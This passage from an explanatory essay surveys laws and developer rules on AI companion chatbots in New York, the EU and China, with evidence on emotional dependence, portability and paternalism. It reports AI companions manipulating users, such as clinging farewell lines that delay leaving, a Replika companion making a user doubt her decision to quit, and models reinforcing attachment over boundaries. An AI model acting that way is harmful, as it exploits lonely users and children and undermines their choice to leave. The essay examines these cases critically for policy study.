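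- suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions
- implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- expressing personal opinions or making emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking about the user's feelings when the user hasn't raised them
- using health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session

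The list also includes encouraging secrecy or self-isolation, promoting self-harm, and producing sexually explicit material. The attorney general can add features by regulation and seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

Kirk and colleagues found that warmth can increase attachment without improving mental health, which gives some support for limiting warmth. But the participants were adults, and the trial didn't show which part of the warmth mattered, so New York can't use it to decide whether a flattering remark is worse than a personal opinion.

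There is less evidence against chatbot memory. Akbulut and colleagues found that a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations didn't make adults feel closer to it over five days, though it might have more effect over a year, or on a child. Memory is also useful. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A child tells a chatbot about her peanut allergy, then asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts, and New York's law may prevent the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her.

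The same think tank asks whether "I'm proud of you for telling me that" would count as encouragement or illegal flattery. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes its analyst Justine Gluck, who says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media calls the law the strongest of its kind in the country. Both can be right, since a vague law may frighten companies into removing helpful features along with harmful ones.

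The European Commission proposed a more targeted rule on 17 September 2026, as part of the KIDS Act. Article 14 would bar chatbots open to minors from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", according to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026). It would also stop chatbots from reusing what a minor told them in earlier conversations, but with a safety exception that New York's law lacks. A chatbot could presumably still warn a child about peanuts if the child had previously mentioned an allergy. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree to the proposal before it became law.

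### Testing for a harm that builds slowly

A regulator can check a single reply for flattery, but dependence may develop over hundreds of replies that look harmless. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her and promises always to be there, but no single message would fail a safety test.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment grew over weeks, so a company that tested only single conversations would have found that people enjoyed the warm chatbot and seen little reason to worry.

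A proper test would be slow and large. Roughly 25.3% of people with a warm chatbot showed the pattern of rising distress and falling enjoyment, compared with 21% of those with a cold one. For a simple comparison of two versions, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. The number 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. With these shares:

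*n* ≈ 7.84 × 0.355 ÷ 0.00185 ≈ 1,500

A company would need about 3,000 people for a month to test one change, and it may replace the underlying model a few months later. Such a trial would be hard to justify with children, because the researchers would be giving some of them a chatbot to see whether they became dependent on it.

New York bans the conduct itself, so the state doesn't have to prove that a flattering chatbot made anyone dependent. The ban also covers flattery that would have done no harm. The Commission's wording is closer to what people fear, but a company could argue for years about whether its design was "likely" to create dependence.

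The KIDS Act would also require companies to monitor the risks after release, which could reveal slow changes that earlier tests had missed. Very small and small businesses would be exempt, which may be a serious gap because a companion app can have many users with few staff. Roeingh also points out that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention training, which is where much of a chatbot's warmth comes from.

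### Why Europe's ban on manipulation may miss companions

The European Union already bans some manipulation by AI. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) write that it has no legal framework specifically for companions, but that the AI Act may apply to them. Article 5 of that Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids manipulation only if several conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
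2. Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

This leaves out a lot, including the line that De Freitas and colleagues tested ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). A company that chose the line because it delays goodbyes might well meet the first condition, and people did stay when they had meant to leave. But they stayed less than a minute and a half longer on average, which few people would call significant harm.

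Slow dependence may do serious harm, but tracing that harm to a particular technique or decision can be difficult. If the companion became clingy during training, the company can deny that the clinginess was purposefully manipulative. The Act's preamble helps users somewhat, because it recognises that harm can accumulate over time and that a company need not have intended it.

Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it may suit a case about a child better. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, and a court would have to decide whether loneliness counts as a "social situation". Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the ban may discourage the worst designs even if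 courts seldom apply it.

### China's rules and the companions that disappeared

China regulates AI companions for adults as well as children. Five government bodies published rules on 10 April 2026 that took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", but not customer service, education or work tools.

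Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI, alert those who show signs of excessive dependence, and send a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user asks to stop, the service must stop immediately and may not prolong the conversation (杨, 2026, *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*). This last rule directly protects the user's ability to leave, and regulators could easily check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit.

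The duty to detect dependence is more troubling, because a company can't judge a user's state of mind without analysing what they say. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that an earlier draft told companies to assess users' emotions and level of dependence "so long as user privacy is protected". But a manipulative company would want a record of who is most dependent. When Character.AI went bankrupt, the data in the proposed sale included risk scores for users it had flagged.

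As the rules took effect, China's largest chatbot companies suspended the feature in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao that let people create their own characters, including romantic partners and recreations of the dead. Some users had spent a year or two building a companion and had less than half a month to say goodbye, according to 刘, 任 and 陈 (2026), in *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时*. 钛媒体's *那些赛博“失恋”的年轻人* reports that the notices from Doubao and Qwen mentioned only an adjustment to product functions. The timing makes the new rules the obvious explanation, but it isn't clear that they required companies to suspend the feature. A company that can't tell how much attachment counts as illegal dependence may decide that the feature isn't worth the risk.

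There is good evidence that some users suffered. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), users described an "emotional void". It is much less certain how many people were affected. The headline of Fortune's *'I still miss him'* (2026) refers to "millions" of bereft users, but the complaints described in its summary come from posts and screenshots on social media, where people who felt relieved or forgot their companion within a week had little reason to post.

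These reports also don't show whether users are better or worse off months later. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the people who became slightly less lonely without AI had volunteered to give it up, unlike Li Linlin, and knew they would get it back.

### Making it possible to leave

A user may want to leave the company but keep the companion, or to stop using the companion altogether. The company may also change or close the service before the user decides to leave.

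Portable memory helps someone who wants to change companies. Brandie could take Daniel's stored notes to a competitor. The researcher Jaime Banks found that some users of the companion app Soulmate tried to recreate their companions elsewhere when it closed in 2023. European data protection law already gives people a right to a copy of the data they have provided, in a format that other software can read. This should cover what a user typed, but probably not the model that produced the replies, so the companion may sound different after the move.

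Portability limits a company's power over users, because they can move to a competitor if the company raises its prices or changes a companion's character. It doesn't help someone who wants to give up the companion, and it might make that harder, since the user can always restore the companion. A deletion button that works at once and a companion that says goodbye without pressing the user to stay would help that person more. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend technical and emotional support for leaving, as well as memory that users control.

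Emotional support might include letting users reduce contact gradually, on a schedule they set, or offering a proper farewell. Many participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial chose to say goodbye when they could have finished without doing so. However, a company that wants users back may be tempted to write a farewell that makes them doubt their decision. One Replika user's companion did this to her.

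When a company ends its service before the user quits, users mainly need notice and a copy of what they shared. The closure plan that Knox and colleagues want companies to publish at launch would be even better, because people could read it before they became attached. Such a plan might also have made the Character.AI sale less alarming for users if it had promised that they could delete their chats before any transfer.

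American law has barely addressed notice before a companion changes or a way for users to take its memory elsewhere. The four principles that Tobey and colleagues identify in the twelve state laws instead concern disclosure, minors, crises and false claims of professional expertise. The omission is surprising, because both measures protect users' ability to leave without restricting what anyone may enjoy.

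### What developers ask of their own models

Some developers publish their own rules on emotional reliance. An October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, instructed them to support people's ties to the wider world and avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first of these as the foundation, within limits the company sets.

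The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide its Claude models comes closer to the philosophers' test. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution forbids persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. It also suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

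The two approaches could lead to different responses when a user asks for something that may not be good for him. If a man requests a jealous girlfriend, putting human intent first counts in favour of giving him one, because he has clearly stated what he wants. Considering what he would endorse on reflection gives more reason for caution, but also gives the model more room to substitute its own judgement for his. Both companies include safeguards against the extremes, so their models may behave similarly in practice.

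Public tests of whether models follow such rules are limited. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the company scored an updated GPT-5 as 97% compliant with its standards, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations and ran the scoring itself. The earlier score also shows that a model can fall well short of its developer's intentions while millions of people use it.

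Outside researchers found less encouraging results. Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, Giada Pistilli and Yacine Jernite tested four models from different developers on INTIMA (2025), their benchmark of 368 prompts based on how people describe their AI companions. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. The developers have since replaced those models, and replies to single prompts don't show what happens over months. A friendly reply that reinforces companionship may also be the right one for a lonely person.

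A published rule is still useful because outsiders can check whether the company follows it. But the documents don't bind companies that build companions on other models, and a company can rewrite its own rules whenever they become inconvenient.

### Whether the rules are paternalistic

Defenders of free choice object that these laws treat adults as if they couldn't manage their own lives. This is a strong objection to what happened in China, where people lost companions they had chosen and wanted to keep. It is weak against a rule that a chatbot must stop when its user asks, because that rule enforces the user's own decision. Rules on notice, deletion and portable memory are just as hard to call paternalistic.

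Reducing warmth for every adult is harder to justify. One argument for limits is that people sometimes want protection from their own later impulses. When Allcott and colleagues let people set limits on their future phone use, many did, and they used social media substantially less. A companion could similarly ask a new user whether it should discourage conversations after midnight or mention friends she has not seen for a while. Since she would choose the limit herself, a company that kept her to it for a reasonable time would be respecting her judgement. A fixed limit for everyone would need stronger evidence of harm than the trials have so far produced.

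New York's law is meant to protect children, but it affects adults too. A company may offer the restricted features only to someone whose age it has checked by an approved method, and the user's word isn't enough. Adults must therefore give up some privacy to talk to a companion that claims to have feelings. To limit this loss of privacy, the law requires companies to delete the information afterwards and to offer at least one method that preserves anonymity or needs no government identification.

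For children, the dispute is mostly about who should decide. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. In his veto message, reproduced in California Legislature records, he supported safeguards but feared that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a ban. Connecticut has since adopted a test similar to the bill's. The European Parliament has asked for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The Commission's proposal limits how chatbots behave towards minors but, unlike its rule for social media, sets no minimum age.

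Others would leave more to families. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes blanket bans and age verification, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects similarly to a bill in the US Congress. They have a point. A 17-year-old and a 10-year-old need different things, but New York's law applies the same rules to both and makes no exception for parents who approve of a companion.

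But parents can't supervise AI use they don't know about. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a survey of 970 French children and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but based on parents' answers, the figure was 26%. Of the children that age who used generative AI, 14% said they confided in it.

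In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust so that she can make her own choices once she is able to. On this view, restricting a child's use of an AI companion at 12 can serve the autonomy she will have at 20, particularly if the companion would otherwise replace the friendships in which she learns to disagree with people. Feinberg meant the argument to limit parents as well as governments. For example, if a teenager tells a chatbot that he may be gay before he dares to tell his family, a parental control that lets his father read the conversation would not protect the teenager's interest in his own future.
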